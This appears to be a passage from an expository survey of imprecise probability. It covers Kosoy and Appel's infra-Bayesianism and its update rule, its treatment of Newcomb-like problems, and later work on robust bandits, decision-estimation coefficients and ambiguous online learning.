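Jon Williamson raises a practical objection to indeterminate belief, arguing that it leads to paralysis because the donor has to act and her beliefs don't settle how. If she breaks every such deadlock with her best guess, she will act just like someone with sharp probabilities, and it is hard to see what purpose the set serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that imprecise probability was meant partly to represent options as incomparable. The donor also still differs from someone with sharp probabilities in what she takes to be required of her. As with the tennis match, a small improvement to one project settles the choice for a donor who considered the two exactly equal, but need not settle it for one whose distributions differ widely.

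## Infradistributions and an update rule that keeps plans consistent

If an agent follows Ellsberg's pattern and keeps to her plans, a payment she now knows she won't receive must still affect her choice. Infra-Bayesianism allows for this by storing information about such payments in the belief itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published the theory online in 2020, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and a series of posts that followed.

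### Why a set of distributions is not enough

The motivating example starts with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward between 0 and 1. In an environment called Copy, she gets 1 if her word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In another, called Reverse Heads, she gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever she says. If it lands heads, she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". She cannot assign probabilities to the two environments.

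| Says after heads | Says after tails | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Under maximin, the best of these plans is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so conditioning on it leaves the agent as unsure between them as before. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, and saying "tails" would earn 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both words have lower expectation 0, so she no longer has a reason to follow her plan.

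Conditioning has removed what she stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. In Copy, the plan earns 1 after tails, which contributes 0.5 to her expected reward. In Reverse Heads, the reward after tails contributes 0.25. If she keeps these amounts and adds half of whatever she earns after heads, saying "heads" gives 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. The lower value is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", as in the table, so she says "tails".

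### Pairs of a measure and a constant

Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*). The measure *m* gives every state a weight of zero or more, and the weights need not add up to one. The constant *b* is also zero or more. For a gamble *f* with payoffs between 0 and 1, let *m*(*f*) be the sum of its payoffs multiplied by their weights. The value of *f* over a set *H* of pairs is

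$$E(f) = \min_{(m,b) \in H} \big(m(f) + b\big).$$

After the coin lands heads, the pairs for Copy and Reverse Heads both have weight 1/2 on heads, with *b* = 0.5 for Copy and *b* = 0.25 for Reverse Heads. Kosoy explained in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP that the constant *b* represents expected utility in the branches that did not occur, and the scale of the measure represents how probable the present branch was beforehand.

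An *infradistribution* is a nonempty, closed, convex set of such pairs, scaled so that *E*(0) = 0 and *E*(1) = 1. It must also contain every pair that can be added without changing the value of any gamble, so that two sets that give the same values represent the same belief. Some of these extra pairs have negative weights. For example, lowering the weight of one state by 0.1, even below zero, and raising the constant by 0.1 never lowers the value of a gamble, because no payoff exceeds 1. The pairs that determine the minimum never need negative weights.

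One can also define an infradistribution without mentioning pairs, as a rule *E* that gives each gamble a value. The rule must be continuous, with *E*(0) = 0 and *E*(1) = 1. It must be monotone, meaning that raising payoffs never lowers the value. It must also be *concave*, which means that for any *p* between 0 and 1,

$$E\big(pf + (1-p)f'\big) \ge p\,E(f) + (1-p)\,E(f').$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that every infradistribution yields such a rule and that every such rule comes from exactly one infradistribution. If the rule is linear, so that the inequality is always an equality, it is the expectation under a single probability distribution. Concavity means that the value of a mixture of two gambles is never below the average of their values. This is a form of risk aversion and resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion.

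A credal set is the special case in which every pair that matters has total weight 1 and constant 0. Kosoy and Appel call these infradistributions *crisp*. With a credal set, halving all the payoffs of a gamble halves its lower expectation, which is not true of infradistributions in general.

### The update rule

Suppose the agent learns that an event *L* has happened. To update, she needs a gamble *g* that describes what she would have received if *L* had not happened. The value of *f* after the news is

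$$E(f \mid L, g) = \frac{E(f \text{ on } L,\ g \text{ off } L) - E(0 \text{ on } L,\ g \text{ off } L)}{E(1 \text{ on } L,\ g \text{ off } L) - E(0 \text{ on } L,\ g \text{ off } L)}.$$

The first term is the value, before the news, of a plan that pays *f* if *L* happens and *g* if it does not. The rule subtracts one number from this value and divides the result by another, and neither number depends on *f*. The rule is therefore dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent ranks her options after the news as she ranked the corresponding plans before it, provided those plans pay the same outside *L*.

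For each pair, the update removes the measure's weight outside *L* and adds the expected value of *g* over that region to the constant. It then lowers all the constants by the same amount and multiplies every pair by the same factor. Rescaling each measure separately, as ordinary conditioning does, would lose information about which measures made *L* more probable.

With a single distribution, the payoff outside *L* contributes the same amount to every term and cancels, leaving the expected payoff on *L* divided by the probability of *L*, which is Bayes's rule. An ordinary Bayesian can therefore update without considering what would have happened otherwise. When the worst case can change with the gamble, the payoff outside *L* no longer cancels.

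In Ellsberg's urn, let *t* be the unknown probability of green, so that blue has probability 2/3 − *t*. The agent learns that the ball is not blue, and *c* is what she would have received if it had been. Before the news, the value of a plan is

$$\min_{0 \le t \le 2/3} \Big[\tfrac13 f(\text{red}) + t\, f(\text{green}) + \big(\tfrac23 - t\big)c\Big].$$

Suppose she had chosen between "green or blue" and "red or blue", so that *c* = 1. The bet on green is worth 2/3 whatever *t* is, and the bet on red is worth 1/3 in the worst case, where *t* = 2/3. The plan that pays only on blue is worth 0 in the worst case, and the plan that always pays 1 is worth 1. The update therefore subtracts 0 and divides by 1, so after she learns "not blue", green is still worth 2/3 and red 1/3, and she keeps her bet on "green or blue". Under the generalized Bayes rule, she would have wanted to change it.

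If blue would have paid nothing, the values before the news are 0 for green, 1/3 for red and 1/3 for a sure payment of 1 on either colour. Dividing by 1/3 gives 0 for green and 1 for red. She also still prefers red to green after the news.

| Payment if the ball had been blue | Value of a bet on green after "not blue" | Value of a bet on red after "not blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
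| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The top and bottom rows match two rules for updating belief functions. When *g* is 1 everywhere outside *L*, the formula reduces to Dempster's rule for bets on events, and when *g* is 0 there, it reduces to the geometric rule. In the three prisoners example, each rule led Adam to a sure loss because he applied it after either answer, regardless of what he stood to gain after the other. If he instead sets *g* to what his best plan would pay after the other answer, he will not buy back a ticket when the plan was to sell it and leave it sold.

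Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, before infra-Bayesianism. They stated it in terms of preferences over actions rather than sets of pairs. Kosoy considers the main novelty of her own work to be its link between imprecise probability and the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

### What consistency costs

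To keep plans consistent, the updated belief must depend on more than the evidence. If two people know the same things about the urn and hear the same news, one can value a bet on green at 0 and the other at 2/3 because they had different side bets on blue. This is reasonable for a rule that guides choices, though it would be odd to treat the result as a description of what someone believes about the ball.

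In the bottom row of the table, the updated infradistribution is equivalent to a single distribution that gives green probability 2/3, although the agent has not learned how many green balls there were. In the top row, it is equivalent to certainty that the ball is red, which she has no reason to believe. In both cases the update replaces her ignorance with the worst case for the plans she was comparing. The generalized Bayes rule gives red the bounds 1/3 and 1, which describes her evidence much better.

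With a payment of 1/2 on blue, the result is neither a distribution nor a credal set. The value of *f* becomes the smaller of

$$\tfrac12 f(\text{red}) + f(\text{green}) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12 f(\text{red}) + \tfrac12.$$

A bet that pays 1/2 on green is now worth as much as one that pays 1. Once green pays more than blue, the worst case is the urn with no green balls, so raising the prize on green doesn't change the bet's value. A guaranteed payment of 1/2 has value 3/4. These values rank options correctly, but the agent should not use them as prices.

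She also has to know *g*, which means knowing what she would have done in branches she is no longer in. Suppose that in the coin example she would have said "heads" after tails, which Diffractor and Vanessa call a bad move. The constants are then 0 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" has value 0.25 and saying "tails" has value 0, so she should say "heads". This agrees with the table of plans, where "heads, heads" is better than "tails, heads". But the lower expectation of "heads, heads" is only 0.25, and she can't raise it by changing what she says after only one of the two results. An agent who already has the best plan will therefore keep to it under the update rule, but she can't rely on the rule to find it.

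The same dependence affects how an agent compares hypotheses. She can hold several infradistributions and give each a prior weight. Kosoy and Appel prove an analogue of Bayes's theorem in which she updates each one separately and multiplies its weight by the denominator of the update rule. For a single distribution, the denominator is the probability of *L*. In general, it measures how much her expected value depends on what happens within *L*, given what happens outside it.

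Suppose she gives weight 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to an urn with thirty balls of each colour. For the second urn, the multiplier is 2/3, the probability of "not blue", whatever she would have received on blue. For Ellsberg's urn, the multiplier is 1 if blue would have paid 1 and only 1/3 if it would have paid nothing. Her weight on Ellsberg's urn therefore rises to 0.6 in the first case and falls to 1/3 in the second, even though she learns only "not blue" in both.

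If a hypothesis implies that nothing the agent does after *L* can change the worst case, its multiplier is zero and the hypothesis drops out. If this holds for every hypothesis, she cannot update. For example, suppose she learns that the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is blue, and a red or green ball would have paid nothing. The denominator is then zero, because the urn may contain no blue balls.

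The rule has one advantage over maximum-likelihood updating. As long as *g* stays the same, updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once.

### When the environment predicts the agent

The payoff outside *L* can also depend on the agent's own policy. In *counterfactual mugging*, which Kosoy describes to Filan, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent who would have handed over the $100 after heads. Before the toss, an agent who would pay expects to gain $499,950, and one who would refuse expects nothing. An agent who conditions on heads sees only a loss of $100, so she refuses.

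No fixed *g* can represent this choice, because being willing to pay changes what happens after tails. Kosoy and Appel therefore assign a separate infradistribution to each policy. They call this assignment a belief function, but it is unrelated to Dempster and Shafer's belief functions. After heads, the infradistribution for the policy of paying has a large constant from the million dollars and the one for refusing has none, so the agent pays.

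They can also represent some of these problems without making the environment depend directly on the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Under the agent's hypothesis, either prediction is possible, but she receives an enormous reward if her action contradicts the prediction, so a wrong prediction is never the worst case. The worst case is $1 million if she takes only the closed box and $1,000 if she takes both, so she takes only the closed box.

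Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary reward Nirvana. In a more natural version, which looks less like a hack, a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the worst case again excludes contradictions.

The device fails if the agent never has a chance to show that a prediction was wrong. Suppose she can see into the boxes, and the predictor fills the first only if it expects her to take that box alone after seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects her to take both, she finds the box empty and cannot show what she would have done with a full one. The empty box is therefore always a possible worst case, even if she plans to take only the first box when it is full. Assigning an infradistribution directly to each policy still works, but such a hypothesis is harder to learn with a practical algorithm.

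### Building infradistributions from parts

Most constructions in ordinary probability have counterparts here, most easily stated using the value *E*. A *mixture* averages the values that several infradistributions give to each gamble, so the agent averages between hypotheses while assuming the worst within each one. A *pushforward* changes the description of the outcomes. If *s* turns each outcome *x* into a report *s*(*x*), the value of a gamble *f* on the report is the value of the gamble that pays *f*(*s*(*x*)) when the outcome is *x*. Mixing and pushing forward give the same result in either order.

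An *infrakernel* is an uncertain process that assigns an infradistribution over outputs to every input. With infinitely many inputs, it must also satisfy continuity conditions. Suppose a device has two positions and changes position at each step with a probability between 2/3 and 1. The infrakernel for one step assigns each current position a credal set, which contains every distribution over the next position that gives a change a probability in that range.

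The *semidirect product* joins a belief about an input to an infrakernel. If *E* is the belief about the input *x* and *K*ₓ is the infradistribution over outputs *y* for that input, the value of a gamble on both is

$$(E \ltimes K)(f) = E\big(x \mapsto K_x(y \mapsto f(x, y))\big).$$

One finds the value of the gamble for each input, then values the resulting gamble on inputs. For credal sets, this is the same backward calculation that makes a set rectangular, and it has the same drawback. If the device starts in a known position, it is back there after two steps if it changes position both times or neither time. The lower probability of this is 4/9, which requires the chance of changing to be 2/3 at the first step and, at the second, 2/3 if the device changed at the first step and 1 if it did not. If each step has its own fixed chance of changing, whatever the position, the lower probability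 is 5/9.

A *product* is the special case in which the output does not depend on the input. These products are not symmetric, so although infradistributions make updating consistent, the result still depends on whether the unknown switch or the fair coin comes first. Naming the unknowns removes this dependence on order, but an agent who combines it with maximin can still reverse her plans after conditioning.

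Splitting a joint infradistribution into a belief about one variable and conditional beliefs about the other can lose information, whereas an ordinary joint distribution can always be recovered from such parts. For the penny and the dime with separately named biases, chaining the bounds on each coin lowered the lower probability of a match from 0.48 to 0.4, so those bounds do not contain all the information in the joint belief. Kosoy and Appel prove a restricted substitute for conditional probability, which yields, among other things, a version of Bayes's rule for an agent who has only a credal set over her hypotheses.

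### An unfinished logic

Kosoy also hoped to turn infradistributions into a logic for describing hypotheses. For credal sets, "and" means intersection. "Or" means the smallest convex set containing both sets, because their union may not be convex. Ordinary statements fit into this scheme if each one stands for the set of all distributions that give it probability 1.

Some laws of ordinary logic fail here. For example, the statement "the coin is fair, and it either always lands heads or always lands tails" is a contradiction in ordinary logic. But the convex set for the second part contains every possible bias, including 1/2, so the whole statement is equivalent to "the coin is fair".

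In a language like this, each hypothesis would have a description length, so an agent could give more prior weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Kosoy also suggested to Filan that reasoning in it might be easier than in classical logic, where even checking whether simple true-or-false formulas can all be true at once is hard in general. She added that nobody had proved that it is easier.

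In 2023, researchers using Kosoy's ideas tried to give the logic a precise meaning. They wanted it to include statements about other statements, so they needed a mathematical category in which all its operations behaved well. They began with a category that allows only continuous operations, but "and" is not continuous. Suppose one belief is certain that a quantity equals 1/2 − 1/*n*, and another that it equals 1/2 + 1/*n*. These beliefs contradict each other for every *n*, but as *n* grows, both approach certainty that the quantity equals 1/2, so in the limit they agree.

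Allowing discontinuous operations caused a different failure. Translating a statement through two successive changes of description could give a different result from translating it through the combined change. Requiring a weaker kind of continuity did not solve this. The researchers then widened the beliefs so that nearby ones overlap, which makes "and" continuous. But their new category also required that operations never move two beliefs further apart, and "and" can increase the distance by half. Relaxing that requirement brought back the translation problem.

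None of the categories they tried worked, and they could not tell whether the obstacle was technical or something deeper. A simpler logic that excludes statements about statements does work on finite sets and was enough for all their examples.

### Worst cases inside the belief

An infradistribution contains a decision rule, because its definition uses the minimum. An agent with a credal set can recover upper expectations and switch from maximin to another decision rule. A general infradistribution may lose the information needed to do this, because pairs that never determine the minimum make no difference to it. For example, after updating on "not blue" with a payment of 1 on blue, an agent who stores only the infradistribution cannot work out which bets are E-admissible or which has the smallest maximum regret. Readers of the original posts suggested developing versions of the theory for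 other decision rules.

A more basic objection is that the worst case is often a bad guide. In the worst case you will have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody should plan on that basis. Kosoy replies that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, some of which limit how probable a stroke is. The agent can learn such a hypothesis and plan accordingly, and it assumes the worst only about what it can't predict with any of its hypotheses.

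This is a good reply if the hypotheses divide up the uncertainty sensibly. Suppose a meteor may destroy the world tomorrow. Working today is worth 1 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.1 either way. If a single hypothesis leaves completely open whether the meteor will hit, an agent using maximin says goodbye. If there are instead two hypotheses, one with prior weight 0.01 on which the meteor hits and one with weight 0.99 on which it misses, working has an expected value of 0.99, so the agent works. The agent's choice depends on whether the uncertainty is within a hypothesis or between hypotheses, and the update rule does not determine where to put it.

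Some pessimism also makes practical sense. An agent who picks the plan that looks best tends to pick one she has overrated, and random changes to an environment that already works well usually make it worse. But these reasons support expecting somewhat less than the best guess, which is much less pessimistic than assuming an opponent will settle every open question.

Kosoy later questioned whether infra-Bayesianism had needed a good update rule. She wrote that such a rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. An agent can choose her whole policy in advance and follow it without updating. Kosoy was also unsure how general infradistributions need to be. Her theory of agents as parts of the physical world seemed to work better with a class other than credal sets, while her first results on learning pointed to *affine* sets, a narrower class than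 credal sets. An affine set contains every distribution that satisfies certain linear equations. The set for Ellsberg's urn is affine, since its only condition is that red has probability 1/3, but the set for a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 is not.

The posts listed on *Infra-Bayesianism*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, suggest a similar shift. The first posts, from 2020 and 2021, developed the general theory of infradistributions. Those from 2024 and 2025 include work on linear bandits (simple problems of learning by repeated choice), an introduction to learning with credal sets, and a study of decision processes restricted to the crisp case.

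## Learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A learning agent usually starts with a list of hypotheses and has to find out which one fits its environment. The standard guarantees for this kind of learning assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Using credal sets as hypotheses can weaken that assumption, because such a hypothesis can be true without describing everything about the environment.

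### Why the truth has to be on the list

Suppose a Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of *w*. Her probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted average over her hypotheses, so it is at least *w* times the sequence's probability under the true hypothesis. If the penalty for each forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, her total penalty exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1/*w*), however many observations she makes. For *w* = 1/1000, the excess is at most about 6.9. This argument gives no limit if *w* = 0.

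If none of a Bayesian forecaster's hypotheses is true, her forecasts can stay bad forever. Suppose she has two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 0.9 on every toss and that it does so with probability 0.1, and gives each weight 1/2. The actual results alternate, starting with heads. Whenever she has seen equally many heads and tails, her weights are back at 1/2. The next head raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so her probability for another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The next result is always tails, so she makes the same mistake on every second toss, however much data she collects.

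She could add alternation to her list, but no list could be long enough to describe the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the real world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds that of any agent inside it.

Realizability is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents. As with Alice and Bob earlier, a strategy that does well against every opponent in a class may lie outside that class. Kosoy and Pathak connect this to the *grain of truth problem*, the open problem of finding a general and natural class that does contain such a strategy. Realizability can also fail when two players run similar source code, or when one can predict the other.

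The usual response is an *agnostic* guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Such guarantees are often hard to achieve. In some problems of learning from labelled examples, agnostic learning is computationally intractable even though the realizable version is easy. Kosoy and Pathak note that when a learner chooses actions and competes with a finite class of policies, its shortfall grows with the square root of the size of the class, which makes the guarantee useless for a large class.

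### Leaving part of the world open

A partial hypothesis makes predictions about only some things. Suppose a person lays down each odd-numbered coin as he pleases, and a machine then lays down the next coin with the opposite side up. A complete hypothesis has to predict the person's choices, whereas a partial one can require just that each even-numbered coin be the opposite of the one before it, and allow any probability distribution over the odd-numbered coins. An agent who learns this partial hypothesis can win every bet on an even-numbered coin without understanding how the person chooses.

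In general, a hypothesis assigns to each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes. Each time, Nature, an imaginary opponent, chooses any distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that cleans, cooks and moves objects in a home. Fixed probability distributions describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but the residents' behaviour fits only a set of distributions and may depend on how the robot has treated them.

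*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a small example with traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema are unknown constants. The example leaves open how residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, since this may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

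A light that is red for *r* seconds in a cycle of *c* seconds makes drivers wait *r*²/(2*c*) seconds on average. Suppose each cycle lasts 60 seconds. With 20 seconds of red on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, residents wait 3.3 seconds on average if they all go to the beach and 13.3 if they all go to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red on each road, they wait 7.5 seconds on average wherever they go. A cautious planner therefore treats the two destinations alike. It needs to learn the two totals to decide how much green time the crossing road should get, but not how residents divide their trips.

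### The robust bandit game

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the outcome of that choice. Kosoy's thesis introduced a version with credal sets called imprecise bandits, which later papers call *robust bandits*. Before play starts, an adversary picks the true hypothesis *h*\* from a class that the learner knows. Each of the *T* rounds then has four steps.

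1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the credal set *h*\*(*x*).
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is a function it knows.

The value of an arm is its lower expected reward over the credal set, and *V*\* is the value of the best arm, the one that maximin would select if the learner knew *h*\*. *Regret* is the gap between *T* rounds at this value and what the learner expects to earn:

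$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

A learner succeeds if, under every hypothesis in the class, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a robot can deliver a tray along an empty corridor, where it succeeds with probability 0.7, or through a kitchen, where people can make its chance of success anything between 0.5 and 0.9. The corridor has a value of 0.7 and the kitchen 0.5, so *V*\* is 0.7. The table gives expected successes in 1,000 deliveries.

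| People in the kitchen | Always corridor | Always kitchen | Worst-case benchmark | Best fixed action in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obstruct | 700 | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Always help | 700 | 900 | 700 | 900 |

If the people help, a robot that keeps to the corridor has zero regret but misses 200 successes. Adding hypotheses to the class can reduce this apparent weakness by raising the benchmark. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the kitchen succeeds with probability at least 0.8. When the people always help, both hypotheses are true, so a learner with low regret under each must average about 0.8 or better. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that such a learner has to do about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

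### The best action in hindsight

Research on *adversarial bandits* usually measures regret against the single action that would have earned the most over the whole game. In the table, this benchmark is 900 successes when the people help. The benchmark is reasonable when there are few arms. A standard algorithm, Exp3, keeps this regret to about the square root of the product of *T* and the number of arms. The best fixed arm always earns at least the worst-case value, so Exp3 also solves robust bandits with few arms.

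With infinitely many arms, the learner can find a good one only if similar arms give related rewards. An adversary who sees the arm before choosing a distribution can break this relation. In the traffic example, drivers might change their habits abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold, and the best setting in hindsight might be one that nobody would think to try. Kosoy therefore requires regularity only in how the credal set depends on the arm, and accepts a weaker benchmark.

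The hindsight benchmark is also too demanding when one action is a long plan. Suppose the robot makes 20 two-way choices in an episode, and a person secretly rewards only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible sequences. The best plan in hindsight earns the reward every time, so a learner judged against it has to search for that plan. If the true hypothesis also allows the person never to reward anything, the worst-case value is zero, and the learner can have low regret against that value without searching. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that regret against the best action grows exponentially with episode length in some problems of this type.

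### Laws, and a prior over them

In the bandit game, the learner faces the same arms and credal sets in every round. When an agent's actions have lasting effects, the corresponding hypothesis is a *crisp causal law*. It is defined by a set of environments, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history of actions and observations. The law assigns to each policy the credal set over complete histories that these environments can produce under that policy. It is called crisp because it uses credal sets rather than general infradistributions, and causal because the environments depend on the agent's policy only through the actions it has taken. This excludes a predictor like the one in counterfactual mugging.

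An agent can put an ordinary probability prior over such laws. Averaging credal sets with fixed weights gives another credal set, so the theory can still represent the agent's overall belief. But exact weights on the laws seem to bring back the precision that credal sets were meant to avoid. If the agent cannot say how likely the people are to block the kitchen, it is hard to see how the agent can give a law about them a probability of exactly 0.01.

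One reply is that the weights need not be accurate for the agent to learn. Let $\zeta_i$ be the prior weight of law *i*, and let $R_i$ be the agent's regret when nature does its worst within that law. No policy can beat the best worst-case value in the worst case, so no $R_i$ is negative. Therefore

$$\sum_i \zeta_i R_i \le \varepsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad R_i \le \varepsilon / \zeta_i \ \text{for every law } i.$$

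If the weighted average regret is 0.0001 per round, the regret under a law with weight 0.01 is at most 0.01 per round. If the weighted average tends to zero, so does the regret under every law with positive weight. A different prior changes how soon this happens, but not whether.

This is a reason to use the prior for learning, but it does not make the prior an accurate description of the agent's beliefs. It also does not resolve the meteor problem, where the agent's choice depended on whether its uncertainty was within a hypothesis or between hypotheses. This question does not arise for the bandit results because they bound regret under every hypothesis in a class and need no prior.

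### From linear bandits to a general theory

Kosoy's thesis covers hypotheses that restrict only the expected outcome, through linear equations whose coefficients depend on the arm and on unknown parameters. The traffic example has this form, with the two totals as parameters. The thesis gives an algorithm with regret $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, where the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes. But the learner must see more than its reward, such as the number of trips on each road. In some finite games, where there is a gap between the best arm and the next best, regret grows only logarithmically with *T*.

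The bound worsens if the equations only just touch the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the hypothesis fixes the vertical coordinate of the expected outcome. At height 0, an error of 0.01 in the height changes the largest possible horizontal coordinate by only 0.00005. At height 1, the line touches the disc at a single point, and lowering it by 0.01 allows the expected outcome to lie up to 0.14 to either side. Small estimation errors then cause large errors in the worst case. The thesis also proves lower bounds for special cases, which show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

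Appel and Kosoy extended the theory beyond linear problems by generalizing the *decision-estimation coefficient*, a measure of how hard it is to learn to act well. In the original version, due to Dylan Foster and colleagues, every hypothesis *M* gives each action an exact distribution. Let $f^M(a)$ be the expected reward of action *a* under *M*, let $\bar M$ be the learner's current estimate, and let $D_H$ be the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The coefficient is

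$$\min_{p}\ \max_{M}\Big\{ \max_a f^M(a) - E_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a)\big] \ :\ E_{a \sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a), M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

The learner chooses a distribution *p* over actions. If a hypothesis *M* makes very different predictions from the estimate for those actions, trying them will reveal whether *M* is true. The dangerous hypotheses make almost the same predictions as the estimate for the actions in *p*, but imply that a better action exists. The coefficient is the largest regret that such a hypothesis can cause when the learner chooses *p* to make that regret as small as possible.

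Credal sets require a different notion of distance. If the learner's predicted distribution belongs to the credal set of *M*, data drawn from that distribution cannot count against *M*, even if the set also contains very different distributions. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the estimate is from being contained in the credal set, which differs from how far the set is from being contained in the estimate. They also replace the sharp cutoff at ε² with a gradual one, because the original algorithm gave no guarantee for hypotheses beyond the cutoff.

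An estimate can also be too optimistic without contradicting a true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the arm in fact yields 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction always satisfies the hypothesis, so its measured error is zero, even though the learner receives less than it predicted every time.

To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is far from it. A pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecast overstates the reward. The estimator sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep profiting forever. This limits both kinds of error. For a finite class of hypotheses *H*, the total error is at most ln(2|*H*|/δ) with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 hypotheses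 and δ = 0.01, this is about 12, close to what ordinary Bayesian updating achieves when its hypotheses include the truth.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner can keep its estimation errors small, regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can achieve this. The theory gives less exact growth rates than the original. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the upper bound on regret is about *T*^(3/4), but the lower bound is about *T*^(1/2).

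For linear robust bandits, the new bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, where Kosoy's grew with its square. The other application is to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and nature chooses each transition from a credal set. Suppose there are *S* states, *A* actions, episodes of *H* steps, and *T* episodes. The best earlier bound and the new one are

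$$\tilde O\big(H^2 (S A T^2)^{1/3}\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\big).$$

The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, but it assumes that nature can behave in at least one way under which the expected total of the remaining rewards never exceeds 1. The earlier work did not assume this, which accounts for one of its factors of *H*. Without that factor, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when *T* is greater than *S*⁷*A*. With ten states and four actions, that requires more than 40 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar rate.

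### Predicting a set of labels

A simpler setting has neither rewards nor probabilities. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that predicts a car's motion from the laws of physics and the car's design, without assuming anything about the driver. The true hypothesis assigns to each situation a set of possible next positions. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it contains the car's actual next position and no position that the true hypothesis rules out.

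A learner can fail by ruling out something that happens (overconfidence) or by allowing something impossible (underconfidence). It discovers overconfidence immediately but may never discover underconfidence, because it sees only what happened and not what could have happened. Some outcomes that the true hypothesis permits may also never occur, so the learner cannot expect to identify the whole set of permitted outcomes.

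Learning is slower when each hypothesis describes only part of the world. Suppose there are 1,000 switches and 1,000 hypotheses, each of which is that a different switch is always on, while every other switch may be on or off. A learner can be forced to make 999 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates only one hypothesis. If every hypothesis instead predicted every switch exactly, a learner that followed the majority of the surviving hypotheses would eliminate at least half of them with each mistake, so it would make fewer than ten mistakes.

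Kosoy proves that, for any class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes that the best learner cannot avoid over *N* predictions either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √*N* up to logarithmic factors, or is proportional to *N*. Kosoy counts mistakes rather than lost reward and assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class, so these bounds are not directly comparable with those for bandits.

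### A learner that runs in polynomial time

None of these results showed that a computer could find a good arm quickly. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first such guarantee for a special case of Kosoy's linear setting. Arms and outcomes are points in Euclidean balls, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis allows exactly those distributions whose expected outcome *y* satisfies

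$$Cy + Bx + d = 0,$$

where the learner does not know the matrices *B* and *C* or the vector *d*. The equations must have a solution for every arm, and must stay a minimum distance away from the situation where they only just touch the ball of outcomes.

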